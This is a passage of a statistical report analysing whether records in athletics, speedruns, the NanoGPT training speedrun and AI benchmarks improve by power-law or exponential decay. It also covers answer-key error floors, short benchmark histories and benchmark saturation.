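Earlier forecasters had similar trouble. Outside's *Relax, We're Nowhere Near the End of World Records* recounts that the engineer Arthur Kennelly calculated in 1906 that someone would eventually run a mile in 3:58.1. John Landy beat that time in 1954, and the record kept falling for another 45 years. In 1981 the marathon runner Ron Hill suggested 2:05 as a realistic limit for his event. Thoroughbred racing does seem to have levelled off, and the same article reports that winning times have mostly stagnated since the 1950s. Limits in sport may well exist, and forecasters have mainly been wrong about where they lie.

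Smith (1988), in *Forecasting Records by Maximum Likelihood*, fitted several models to records in the mile and the marathon. His method also uses years without a new record, because the best performance in such a year must have fallen short of the standing record. He found that mile records had improved linearly since 1931, while marathon records had improved steadily until 1965 and only slightly afterwards. His short-term forecasts were satisfactory, but he had serious reservations about using regression to predict long-term limits.

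Later results justified the reservations, since extrapolating the earlier curves would have given wrong forecasts for both events. Between 1982 and 2026, the mile improved by only about 2%, though it had shown no sign of levelling off, while the marathon, which had seemed to be levelling off, improved by nearly 7%.

Smith's approach did better when a later analyst used it without a limit. Significance's *When might we see a marathon world record* (2014) fitted his model to the best marathon of each year since 1988, assuming that speed rises linearly. It predicted that the year's best time would fall below two hours between 2030 and 2037, and that the record might do so a few years earlier. The forecast slightly underestimated the pace of improvement, but it was much closer than Hill's limit.

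The University of Amsterdam's *The ultimate 100 meter records* (2025) describes how the mathematicians John Einmahl and Yi He estimated the best possible 100-metre times from the statistics of exceptional performances, without extrapolating records. They concluded that little room for improvement remains. This supports a nearby limit, but it doesn't show whether records will approach that limit exponentially.

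### Floors made of faulty questions

Unlike running, benchmarks can have mistakes in their answer keys or automatic tests that reject valid solutions, and these defects set a minimum error rate. Two audits published in 2026 found many such defects. Epoch AI's corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, in which a system repairs real software and automatic tests check the repair, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

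Neither percentage is the floor. OpenAI selected the 138 problems because models often failed them, so they were more likely than the rest to be faulty. They make up 27.6% of the benchmark, and the faulty ones among them come to about 16% of the whole. That 16% isn't the floor either. The problems that OpenAI did not audit may contain more faults, which would raise the floor. But a bad test may reject one correct repair and accept another, and a model that saw the official repair during training can reproduce it and pass, both of which would lower the floor.

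The FrontierMath figure counts problems that contained an error, but a correct solver would not necessarily lose the mark on every one. Epoch's corrections also changed the floor, because repaired problems no longer held scores down. A floor estimated from the old version therefore does not apply to the new one.

Such audits make the first assumption of the exponential argument very plausible for benchmarks. They don't support the second, because errors in an answer key provide no evidence about whether each new system closes a constant share of the gap.

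Erdil and Sevilla accept the first assumption too, although they found no slowdown towards a floor in their data. A defender of exponential decay can reply that a distant floor barely affects early improvements.

A constructed example shows how little a short history reveals about a floor. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 2% of the questions, the first system has an error rate of 50%, and each new record closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the error rate and 2%. The error rate then decays exponentially towards a floor of 2%. In log-odds, however, the first improvement is 0.39, the fourth is 0.27 and the thirteenth is 0.14. A power law fitted to the first four has an exponent of −0.26, well above −1, so an analyst who trusted the formula would conclude that the benchmark has no floor. The floor becomes obvious only when the improvements fall to 0.054 at the twentieth and 0.007 at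 the thirtieth, beyond the end of any history that Erdil and Sevilla had.

The start is slow because, when the error rate is far above 2%, closing a fifth of the gap removes almost a fifth of all mistakes, and repeated reductions of that kind are steps of similar size in log-odds.

The reply works as a defence, because weak shrinkage over a short history is compatible with exponential progress towards a floor. But if the floor has no visible effect on the records, the records can't support it. The case for exponential decay then depends on inspecting the questions and on the unproven assumption of a constant share. The example also doesn't support a nearby floor, which would have made the improvements shrink faster.

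### Measuring progress towards a floor

Log-odds treat a perfect score as reachable. If the error rate can't go below some floor *f*, an analyst should measure progress by the gap above *f*. One way is to replace the log-odds with

$$\ln\left(\frac{p-f}{1-p}\right),$$

which equals the ordinary log-odds when *f* is zero and falls without limit as the error rate approaches *f*. On this scale, a system that halves a small gap above the floor gets as much credit as one that halves a small error rate on a benchmark without a floor.

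The choice of *f* can change the apparent pattern. The table uses the invented benchmark from the start of the report, on which the error rate falls from 30.6% to 20.0% in four improvements. Each row shows the same four improvements measured above a different assumed floor, and the last column gives the exponent of the best-fitting power law.

| Assumed floor | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Exponent |
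|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.213 | 0.143 | 0.114 | 0.096 | −0.57 |
| 2% | 0.225 | 0.153 | 0.122 | 0.105 | −0.55 |
| 10% | 0.297 | 0.216 | 0.184 | 0.167 | −0.42 |
| 15% | 0.386 | 0.308 | 0.289 | 0.295 | −0.21 |
| 18% | 0.482 | 0.428 | 0.465 | 0.602 | +0.12 |

A floor of 2% makes almost no difference. With a floor of 15%, the improvements nearly stop shrinking after the second. Progress that closes a constant share of the gap looks like this on the new scale, and the four improvements do close similar shares: 28%, 24%, 23% and 24%. With a floor of 18%, the later improvements are larger than the earlier ones, so progress seems to speed up.

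An analyst might hope to let the data choose the floor. If every improvement closes the same share of the gap, then the gap shrinks by the same factor from the first record to the third as from the third to the fifth. Writing $e_1$, $e_3$ and $e_5$ for the error rates at those records, the floor must satisfy

$$(e_3-f)^2 = (e_1-f)(e_5-f), \quad\text{so}\quad f = \frac{e_1e_5-e_3^2}{e_1+e_5-2e_3}.$$

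With error rates of 30.6%, 23.6% and 20.0%, the estimated floor is 16.2%. If the last system had answered ten more of the 1,000 questions correctly, the estimate would drop to 10.2%, and with eighteen more it would be about zero. Differences of ten or eighteen questions could easily be due to luck. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the number that a system with a 20% error rate gets wrong has a standard deviation of about 13.

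Estimating the floor by inspecting the questions is safer, since that estimate doesn't depend on the curve. The floor estimate matters most when systems are already close to the floor. On a benchmark with a 2% floor, a fall in error from 3% to 2.5% measures 0.19 in ordinary log-odds. Counting only the error above the floor, the same fall measures 0.70, because the system has eliminated half of its remaining avoidable mistakes.

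## The case that the form depends on conditions

Random search produces exponential decay when the possible results have a hard limit. Other distributions of results produce power laws, and one common distribution produces improvements that don't shrink at all. If setting records resembles a search, neither formula holds in general, and the pattern of improvements depends on what people search through and how much effort they put in.

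### What random search predicts

Suppose every attempt at a task is an independent draw from one fixed distribution of results. Give each result a percentile *p*, so that a result with *p* = 0.1 is just inside the best tenth. Only a draw better than *p* can beat a record at *p*, and that draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and *p*. The new record's percentile is therefore *p* times a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The logarithm of such a number averages −1, so each record lowers ln *p* by 1 on average. Counting the first result as the first record, the *t*th record lies near

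$$p_t \approx e^{-t}.$$

The third record is typically around the best 5% of possible results, and the tenth is around the best 0.005%.

These percentiles are the same for every continuous distribution. The distribution matters only when we convert them into scores. If higher scores are better, the typical *t*th record is the score *x* that a single attempt has probability $e^{-t}$ of beating. The improvement is the difference between one record and the next.

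| Distribution of attempts | Chance of beating *x* | Typical *t*th record | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard edge at *L* | proportional to $(L-x)^m$ | *L* minus a multiple of $e^{-t/m}$ | shrinks by the factor $e^{-1/m}$ each time |
| Exponential tail | $e^{-x/c}$ | $ct$ | always *c* |
| Normal tail | roughly $e^{-x^2/2}$ | about $\sqrt{2t}$ | about $1/\sqrt{2t}$ |
| Gumbel tail | about $\exp(-e^{x/c})$ | $c \ln t$ | about $c/t$ |

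A hard edge gives exponential decay, a normal tail gives a power law with *b* = −0.5, and the Gumbel tail gives a power law with *b* = −1. The exponential tail gives steady improvements, the borderline case of both formulas (*b* = 0).

The number *m* in the first row measures how rare results are near the limit. Suppose a speedrun consists of *m* independent sections, and the player's time on each is spread evenly above some minimum. The total is close to its minimum only if every section is, and the chance of that is proportional to $(L-x)^m$. Each improvement is typically 0.37 times the one before if there is one section and 0.78 times if there are four, which is almost the same as the 0.77 fitted to the invented benchmark. Longer games should therefore approach their limits more slowly, at least in this model.

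A limit alone does not produce exponential decay, because results near it may be much rarer than the first row assumes. Erdil and Sevilla worked backwards from the power law to the distribution that would generate it. If $Q(p)$ is the record time at percentile *p*, then

$$\ln Q(p) \approx \ln Q(e^{-1}) - e^{a}\,\frac{(-\ln p)^{b+1}-1}{b+1}.$$

For *b* below −1 this distribution has a floor, yet records drawn from it approach the floor as a power law. As *b* approaches −1, the logarithms of the times follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians mostly use for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. Erdil and Sevilla suggest that an earlier model of athletic records, by Sevilla and Lindbloom, may need revision because it drew the raw records, rather than their logarithms, from a Gumbel distribution.

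The benchmark data are compatible with attempts whose log-odds follow a normal distribution. Their average exponent was −0.573, with a 95% interval from −0.686 to −0.460. The square-root approximation in the table is meant for large *t*, but it also works for the first four improvements under a normal distribution, which should be about 0.76, 0.55, 0.44 and 0.38 standard deviations. These give an exponent of −0.50, which falls within the interval. However, this is a match on a single number, and other distributions could produce it too.

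Random search also predicts roughly the right amount of noise. Where the tail is roughly exponential, the logarithm of an improvement should have a standard deviation of about 1.28, and Erdil and Sevilla estimate just under 1.1 for both speedruns and benchmarks. The theory therefore explains the size of improvements fairly well, and it can produce either formula.

### Attempts that multiply

Its predictions about timing are much worse. After *N* attempts, the chance that the best so far remains the best after another *k* is $N/(N+k)$, since the best of all $N+k$ is equally likely to be any one of them. A record set on the thousandth attempt has an even chance of standing for at least a thousand more. Erdil and Sevilla use this to prove that, for any continuous distribution, the growth factor of about 2.7 per record mentioned earlier is exactly *e* in the long run.

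The fiftieth record should then take about $e^{50}$ attempts, or 5 × 10²¹. In real histories, the waits between records are steady or grow slowly. This differs so plainly from what a constant rate of attempts would produce that Erdil and Sevilla saw no need for a statistical test.

Only the assumption of a constant rate of attempts needs to change. If players double their attempts, records come sooner, but the tenth record is still typically at the same percentile. The sizes in the table depend on the distribution of attempts, not on how quickly people make them, so a faster-growing number of attempts could correct the dates without changing the sizes.

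In a 2021 model of economic progress, the economist Charles Jones proposed a reason for such growth. As Erdil and Sevilla describe it, people search for recipes, and *N* known recipes can be combined in $2^N$ ways, so each new recipe doubles the number of possible attempts. Total attempts must grow by a factor of *e* per record, so each record requires about 1.4 new recipes, and reaching the fiftieth requires only 72 in total. If people discover recipes at a steady pace, records also arrive at a steady pace.

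Seventy-two tricks is a believable number for a popular game, but no community of players could try 5 × 10²¹ combinations of them. The repair therefore works only if players can discard nearly all the combinations without testing them, which is rather different from drawing at random.

Erdil and Sevilla themselves object that a free choice of distribution and rate can reproduce any history. That objection would no longer apply if someone measured attempts independently, for instance by counting every run that players start, including the ones they abandon.

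### When effort runs ahead of difficulty

The rate of attempts is one way in which effort can matter. Another is through a resource overhang, the early surplus of effort that might lie behind the power law in speedruns. Erdil and Sevilla suggest that improvements might follow a power law while the overhang lasts and then "shift to exponential". Their candidate is a standard equation from Jones's earlier work on economic growth, which for a record time *S* and effort *I* can be written as

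$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = -c\,S^{\psi} I^{\lambda}.$$

Here *t* is calendar time, *c* sets the overall speed, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. With ψ above zero, each further proportional cut becomes harder as the record falls. (Erdil and Sevilla write the exponent as −φ.)

The equation has simple solutions for three paths of effort. These are calculations from the equation and not published findings.

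If effort is constant, integrating gives

$$S^{-\psi} = S_0^{-\psi} + c\,\psi I^{\lambda} t,$$

and the proportional rate of improvement approaches $1/(\psi t)$. That is a power law with an exponent of −1, and the more effort there is at the start, the sooner the history settles into it.

If effort grows by a constant percentage, the record eventually stops following a power law and falls at a steady percentage rate. When λ and ψ both equal 1 and effort grows 5% a month, that rate is about 5% a month.

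If effort shrinks by a constant percentage, the improvements eventually shrink exponentially and the record approaches a floor. This floor exists because people stop working on the task before they make much further progress, not because of the task itself, so renewed interest would take the record below it.

"Exponential" can therefore refer here to either steady improvements or shrinking ones. In Jones's growth model effort usually grows, so Erdil and Sevilla's remark most likely means that the record itself falls exponentially. It would then fall by the same percentage each month, which on a logarithmic scale means constant improvements and no floor. The improvements shrink exponentially only if effort declines. All three results concern improvement per month, and they apply to improvement per record only if records arrive at a steady pace.

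Erdil and Sevilla fitted the equation to their speedrunning data and got poor results, so they doubted that a resource overhang explains the power law. They report no figures for that fit. The fit is also a weak test of the general idea, because record lists don't contain *I*, and a wrong guess about effort would spoil the fit even if the equation were right.

### Trend breaks

Conditions can also change abruptly. In some speedruns, a record that had been improving slowly suddenly begins to fall faster. A single power law or exponential cannot describe such a break, because in both, improvements shrink smoothly apart from noise.

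Erdil and Sevilla left modeling the breaks to later work. Only a few of the 25 categories showed any break and none seemed to show two, so the data could hardly be used to test such a model.

Several bursts of exponential decay, each starting when players find a new technique, can together look like a power law. Berthelot and colleagues described athletics records in roughly this way, with about two and a half exponential periods per event. The straight line over 50 speedrun records might be an artefact of similar bursts. Most categories show no visible break, so large, distinct bursts can't account for the pattern in the average, but bursts too small to notice still could.

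### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, has the best history for studying changing conditions because it has many records and METR has tried to measure the effort behind them. In a July 2026 note, METR counted 82 records up to April 2026 and found a sharp bend at about the nineteenth, in January 2025. Before then, each 1% improvement cost about $200 of contributors' labour. Since then, each has cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work, with no clear upward trend. The later records together cut the training time by 57%, and none cut it by more than 8%.

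*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) lists the individual improvements up to October 2025. The first nine average 17.7% and the next nine average 9.6%. A power law with an exponent of −0.5 can match both averages exactly, and so can an exponential in which each improvement is 0.93 times the one before. The table compares each formula's forecasts with what contributors achieved. Its end point is METR's time of 85.56 seconds for the seventy-eighth record.

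| Average improvement | 1–9 | 10–18 | 19–40 | 41–77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 17.7% | 9.6% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Power law fitted to the first 18 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Exponential fitted to the first 18 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Both forecasts are poor. The power law is too optimistic throughout, by a factor of nearly five at first and more than three later. The exponential starts out too optimistic and ends up too pessimistic, because the improvements stopped shrinking. This pattern is easier to explain by a change of conditions in early 2025 than by either formula with unlucky noise.

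These averages depend on one correction. After the twenty-first record, the organisers banned a compiler setting that saved about three seconds and began timing some steps they had previously left untimed. Together with a newer version of PyTorch, these changes raised that record's official time from 2.933 to 3.014 minutes. The calculation compares the twenty-second record with the higher figure and assumes no similar change between the forty-first and seventy-eighth records.

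### Two readings of the later records

METR's 57% reduction over 63 improvements fits either a constant 1.3% per improvement or a power law with an exponent of −1, in which the improvements fall from about 3.0% after the nineteenth record to 0.7% at the end. The totals can't distinguish the two patterns, but the record table can help. The average improvement from the nineteenth record to the seventy-eighth is 1.4% after adding back the time lost to the new rules. The next table shows how each pattern distributes the same total.

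| Average improvement | 19–29 | 30–40 | 41–77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Equal improvements | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Power law, exponent −0.5 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Power law, exponent −1 | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Equal improvements fit best, but the averages are uncertain because individual steps vary widely. The 22 steps between the nineteenth and forty-first records range from 0.2% to 4.8%. If the later steps vary as much, the difference between the average before the forty-first record and the average after it has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 0.1 points. An exponent of −1 predicts a difference of 1.0 points, which is nearly three standard errors from the observed value. An exponent of −0.5 predicts 0.5 points, which is a little more than one standard error away, so the data don't exclude it.

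A plot of log time against log record number leads to the same conclusion. A power law with an exponent of −1 would appear as a straight line. After correction for the new timing rules, the slope is about −0.4 from the nineteenth record to the forty-first and about −0.8 from there to the seventy-eighth. The curve bends downwards, as it would if each record cut the time by a similar percentage.

Records set since then don't change this conclusion. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) gives the standing record as about 81.8 seconds after 81 records (82 by METR's count). Depending on the count, the last three or four improvements averaged between 1.1% and 1.5%. djdumpling and two classmates then submitted a version 0.6 seconds faster, a gain of 0.7%. An exponent of −1 predicts a gain of that size at this point in the history, but ten of the 22 improvements between the nineteenth and forty-first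 records were also below 0.8%.

Timing differences between machines are larger than most of these steps. On a rented machine with the same type of processor, djdumpling measured 85.9 seconds for code close to the official record. To correct for this, contributors run the old and new versions on one machine and subtract the difference from the official time. Even so, the rules can't guarantee precision at this scale. Jordan and colleagues found that the twenty-third and twenty-fourth records, and probably the twenty-second and twenty-fifth, narrowly missed the required standard, but let them stand because a change by the organisers was probably at fault.

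### Why the improvements might have stopped shrinking

METR interprets the later phase with an equation of the same family as the one for resource overhangs. If *A* is training speed and *R* is research effort,

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = R\,A^{-\beta},$$

where β above zero means that progress gets harder as speed rises. Speed roughly doubled between the 3-minute and 1.5-minute records, and the labour cost of a 1% improvement stayed about the same. So $2^{\beta}$ is close to 1 and β is close to zero. METR was surprised by this and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

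The estimate depends on effort figures that METR itself calls highly uncertain. They come partly from interviews with two prolific contributors, who estimated that they spent 142 hours on six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% improvement. The 142 hours exclude about 500 hours that one of them spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas, a large omission given that METR's estimate for all 82 records is only 1,650 hours.

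The other figures come from a language model that read each submission and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed. Its estimates showed no trend over the history, even though its instructions described later code as more complex. But they agreed poorly with the contributors' own figures. For the forty-sixth record, the model estimated about 7 hours and the contributor reported 40. To compensate, METR raised all the model's estimates by 58%, which corrects the average but would not reveal a trend that the model had missed.

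The contributors gave a plausible reason why the effort per improvement might be stable. They felt that good ideas were becoming harder to find while their tools and intuition were improving, and that these trends roughly cancelled out. Neither has to continue at the same rate.

djdumpling's account suggests another reason. The group tried a couple of dozen changes, and most of the ones that replaced part of the existing method failed, because contributors had spent months tuning that part. The change that worked added a small correction to the model's attention layers and left everything else in place. Contributors can be close to a limit in every direction they have already explored and still find a new direction, and after each such find some of the easy gains are available again. This resembles a series of tiny trend breaks more than a search through one fixed distribution.

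The form may also depend on when contributors choose to submit. A change too small to stand out from the noise can't become a record by itself, so contributors may combine small gains until the total is worth submitting. Improvements per record can then stay level while the underlying ideas get weaker. If METR's labour estimates were reliable enough, they would show this as rising hours per 1% improvement.

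Effort per month clearly changed. After the pause in early 2025, contributors set 20 records in the five months to late October and another 37 by March 2026. Much of the first burst came from one user, classiclarryd, whom the record table credits with nine of the sixteen records from the twenty-fifth to the fortieth. In a comment on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the contributor behind most of those gains called them "pretty surface level" and said they had studied language models for only six months, in their free time. The pause was therefore probably due, at least partly, to a shortage of people looking for improvements.

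The supply of ideas seems to have changed at the bend. In an earlier classification of the records, METR found that the first 20 mostly came from importing or adapting existing techniques. The twelfth record, for example, cut the time by 30% by adopting a newly released PyTorch tool. Only one of those 20 introduced an original invention, the Muon optimiser, whereas a third of the later records did. METR estimated that a 1% improvement took about two hours of effort with an imported idea and roughly eight times as long with an invention. AI agents also seem to do best with existing ideas. On a related track of the contest, Prime Intellect found that they were good at combining known methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

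This overhang differs from the one Erdil and Sevilla considered. Other researchers had already developed the early ideas, and while contributors could still draw on that stock, improvements were large and shrank quickly. Once contributors had to produce more of the ideas themselves, improvements were much smaller but nearly steady. The sequence is consistent with the general claim that conditions determine the form, but not with a shift to exponential decay.

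A new benchmark could easily start with a similar stock, since researchers can apply methods they developed on older benchmarks. If so, its early records would reflect how fast researchers use up that stock, and would be a poor guide to later ones. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the stock lasted for about 18 improvements, more than any benchmark in Erdil and Sevilla's data had in total.

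## What a short benchmark history can and cannot tell

Erdil and Sevilla compared the two formulas on real benchmarks, but the result was inconclusive, mainly because the histories were short. The fits used fewer than four improvements per benchmark on average, and the two curves almost coincide over so short a stretch.

### The benchmarks in the study

Erdil and Sevilla collected results that Papers with Code listed up to November 2021. They kept benchmarks scored by accuracy, precision or error on a scale from 0% to 100%, which covered 318 metrics. This gave them 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, or about 3.6 per benchmark.

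The paper's stated rule of including benchmarks with "eight or more records" in the final dataset doesn't match these counts. A benchmark with eight records has seven improvements, so 435 benchmarks would have at least 3,045 improvements, almost twice the actual number. "Records" may mean any results in the database, including those that did not beat the previous best, but the paper doesn't explain the term.

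The comparison required at least three improvements per benchmark, two to fit the formulas and one to forecast. Only 254 benchmarks qualified. The other 181 had 331 improvements in total, fewer than two each on average. Erdil and Sevilla held out the final improvement on each of the 254 benchmarks and fitted the formulas to the remaining 967, which left 2 to 12 improvements per benchmark, with an average of 3.8.

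The invented benchmark used the coefficients from the power-law fit, *a* = −1.545 and *b* = −0.573. The noise had a variance of 1.16 on the logarithmic scale, which is a standard deviation of about 1.08. Noise of that size typically multiplies or divides an improvement by about 2.9.

The model let benchmarks differ in the general size of their improvements but gave them all the same *b*. Erdil and Sevilla had tried letting *b* vary too, but this did not improve the forecasts. The estimated variation was close to zero, so they fixed the variation at zero to keep the calculation stable. Real benchmarks may still differ in how fast their improvements shrink, because such differences would be hard to detect in histories this short.

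### Forecasting the last improvement

Each model then forecast the held-out improvement on all 254 benchmarks. The table shows the two error measures used earlier for speedruns: L2, which weights large misses more heavily, and L1, the average miss.

| Forecast | Mean L2 error | Mean L1 error |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 24.04% | 16.9% |
| Exponential decay | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Power-law decay | 16.93% | 10.61% |

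The paper does not define the scale of these percentages, so only comparisons between the rows are safe. Both formulas do far better than forecasting no improvement, and Erdil and Sevilla give a *p*-value below 10⁻⁵ for the power law. But that baseline is easy to beat, as it was with speedruns.

The exponential reduces L2 error by about 95% as much as the power law does, and L1 error by 97% as much. Most of the reduction therefore comes from knowing roughly how large improvements are at a given stage, which either formula can estimate.

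### A significant difference that settles little

Erdil and Sevilla call the comparison between the formulas "too noisy to say which model is better". In the next sentence they seem to contradict this, saying that the small differences in error become statistically significant at quite strict thresholds because a benchmark that is hard to forecast with one formula is also hard to forecast with the other. They give no *p*-value for this comparison.

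Both statements can be true. If the L2 error is the square root of the average squared miss, the L1 and L2 errors together imply that the size of a miss has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points across benchmarks. Each model's L1 error, averaged over 254 benchmarks, then has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The models' L1 errors differ by only 0.19 points, which looks like noise.

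But the two models make nearly the same forecasts, so most of this variation cancels in the difference between their misses, as it did for speedruns. The difference of 0.19 points is about 1.6 standard errors if the correlation between their misses is 0.99, and about 4.5 if the correlation is 0.999, which would pass a strict test.

Such a result would show that the power law's forecasts were reliably a little better on benchmarks like these, but not that improvements follow a power law. Suppose one model's forecasts are always higher than the other's by the same small amount, and the actual improvement exceeds both forecasts in 60% of cases. The higher forecasts are then closer in 60% of cases. Over 254 benchmarks, that advantage is more than three standard errors, whether the forecasts differ by a tenth of a point or a thousandth. A small difference in level can therefore be highly significant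 even if neither curve has the right shape.

A model could also have a smaller L2 error only because its forecasts are higher. Improvements are skewed, and with the fitted amount of noise their average is about 1.8 times their median. If both models' forecasts are estimates of the median, the model with slightly higher forecasts will tend to have a smaller L2 error.

The significance may also be overstated. If Erdil and Sevilla tested this difference as they tested the others, they resampled the 254 forecasts but kept the fitted coefficients unchanged. That ignores how a different set of benchmarks could have produced different coefficients. Resampling also treats benchmarks as independent, but one new system can set the latest record on several related benchmarks at once.

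Their conclusion allows for most of this. They say they have "some limited evidence" for the power law, but that the dataset is inadequate to settle the question. The held-out test supports that assessment, and would even if the *p*-value were tiny.

### How much one history can reveal

On the invented benchmark, the power-law and exponential curves differ by less than 8% over the first four improvements, but ordinary noise could easily change a second improvement of 0.143 to 0.05 or 0.42.

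A *log-likelihood gap* measures how strongly a history favours one formula over the other. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the observed improvements' probability under the first formula to their probability under the second. A gap of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1, and a gap of 0 means the history favours neither.

An analyst fits each formula's straight line, against ln *t* for the power law and *t* for the exponential, and adds up the squared distances between the points and the line, a total called the residual sum of squares, or RSS. If the noise is normal with a known variance $\sigma^2$, the gap in favour of the power law is

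$$\frac{\text{RSS}_{\text{exp}} - \text{RSS}_{\text{pow}}}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Now suppose the power law is true. The power-law fit leaves only noise. The exponential fit leaves the same amount of noise on average, plus whatever part of the curve *b* ln *t* a straight line in *t* cannot reproduce. For a history of *n* improvements, the size of that unexplained part depends on

$$S(n) = \min_{c,\,d}\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\ln t - c - d\,t)^2,$$

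which is what remains of ln *t* after the best straight-line fit. The expected gap is therefore

$$\frac{b^2\,S(n)}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For four improvements, the values of ln *t* are 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39. The best-fitting straight line leaves residuals of −0.11, 0.13, 0.08 and −0.09, whose squares add up to 0.043. With *b* = −0.573 and a variance of 1.16, the expected gap is 0.006, or odds of 1.006 to 1.

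The next table applies the formula to longer histories. All its figures are calculations, not published results. The first four rows use the benchmark coefficients, and the last row uses the speedrun coefficients, *b* = −0.934 and a variance of 1.14. The fourth column shows how much the gap varies by chance between histories of the same length.

| Improvements | *S(n)* | Expected gap | Standard deviation of the gap | How often the exponential fits better |
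|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | always a tie |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.006 | 0.23 | 49% |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 46% |
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 43% |
| 49 (speedrun) | 6.55 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 13% |

With two improvements, both lines pass exactly through both points, so the history cannot distinguish the two formulas. With four, the chance variation is nearly forty times the expected gap, so choosing the better-fitting formula is hardly more reliable than tossing a coin. Even for the longest histories in the benchmark fit, the better-fitting formula would be the wrong one 43% of the time.

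A speedrun with 49 improvements is far more informative, with an expected gap that corresponds to odds of about 12 to 1, partly because of its steeper decline. A history of the same length with the benchmark coefficients would have an expected gap of only 0.9 and would favour the exponential about one time in four. If improvements did not shrink at all, *b* would be zero and both formulas would describe a constant, so no history of any length could separate them.

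The error rates on the invented benchmark come from a power law, and a power law does fit them slightly better than an exponential. But if the last system had answered two more of the 1,000 questions wrongly, which could easily happen by chance, the exponential would have fitted better.

These calculations assume that the power law is true, that the noise is independent from one improvement to the next and of known size, and that each history has its own *a* and *b*. The results change little if the exponential is true instead. If it decays at the rate that best matches the power law, the expected gap in its favour is again about 0.006 for four improvements and about 0.08 for twelve. Estimating the noise from the same few points would make it even harder to choose between the power law and the exponential.

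Requiring all benchmarks to share one slope adds some information. An exponential can approximate the power law over four improvements if each one is 0.77 times the last, but over twelve it needs a factor of 0.89. If each benchmark has its own slope, the factor can vary with the length of the history. A single shared factor has to fit the short histories, the long ones, or both less well. Erdil and Sevilla's fit had a shared slope, so their data as a whole contained more information than the table shows for single histories. The extra information is reliable only if improvements shrink at the same rate on every benchmark.

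### What short histories can show

A single short history isn't enough to establish even that improvements are shrinking. With four improvements and the fitted amount of noise, the standard error of an estimate of *b* is about 1.0, nearly twice the size of the average *b* of −0.573. With twelve improvements, it is about 0.43. A benchmark with the average *b* would then be less than one and a half standard errors from zero, where improvements don't shrink, and about one standard error from −1, where the power law begins to imply a floor.

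Many short histories together can show whether improvements shrink. Erdil and Sevilla's pooled estimate of *b* is about ten standard errors below zero, with a standard error of 0.058, so they could be confident that returns diminish on benchmarks while remaining unsure whether the decline is a power law or exponential. Every history of two or more improvements can help to estimate the direction of the trend, which depends on the difference between early and late improvements. The form of the decline can be seen only in the curvature, which is much smaller than that difference.

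Krakauer fitted two S-shaped curves and a straight line to eight record scores over time on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On his criterion for comparing them, where lower is better, the S-shaped curves scored 16.7 and 16.8, and the line scored 29.6. The eight points seem to rule out the line, but they provide no basis for choosing between the two curves, which level off in different ways.

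Even the case against the line is weaker than it looks, because the S-curves have four parameters to the line's two and Krakauer's criterion was designed for larger samples. The standard correction for small samples would reduce the S-curve's advantage from 13 to about 2, or reverse it if the size of the noise counts as another parameter. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, he had nine data points, and the line was better than either S-curve by more than seven.

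A close fit to a few points is also poor evidence. Ho and colleagues checked how well scores on individual benchmarks predicted METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. FrontierMath scores explained 97% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. They warned that the 97% might be so high because only about ten systems had results on both measures.

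### Why the histories stay short

Waiting for longer histories does not work well, because most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, as Ho and colleagues note. For this reason, they put many benchmarks on one scale.

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) offer a simple model of how a fixed test stops distinguishing between leading systems. A question distinguishes best between them when its difficulty is close to what they can do, because they all answer much easier questions correctly and all fail much harder ones. As systems improve, the useful questions become a smaller and harder part of the test, until none are left. Leaked questions speed this up, because a system can get the right answer from memory. The model is theoretical and they do not fit it to scores, but they give the example of SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which systems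 passed human performance within eighteen months.

Researchers can write new questions, but hard ones require scarce experts, and Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise faster and faster as systems improve. Changing the questions also means that new results are not comparable with earlier ones, so the count of improvements starts again.

Fast progress makes this worse. It produces records more often, but its larger steps leave room for fewer of them on each benchmark. On a test with 41 questions, a score of one right answer and a score of one wrong answer are about 7.4 units of log-odds apart. If each record improves on the last by half a unit, about fifteen improvements fit in that range.

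### FrontierMath Tier 4

The hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, Tier 4, went through this whole process in little more than a year. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, often spending weeks on each. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and Epoch AI's website suggested that some problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

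The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 problems and removed 7. Of the remaining 43, two are public and 41 count towards the score, so 97.6% means Astra got one problem wrong.

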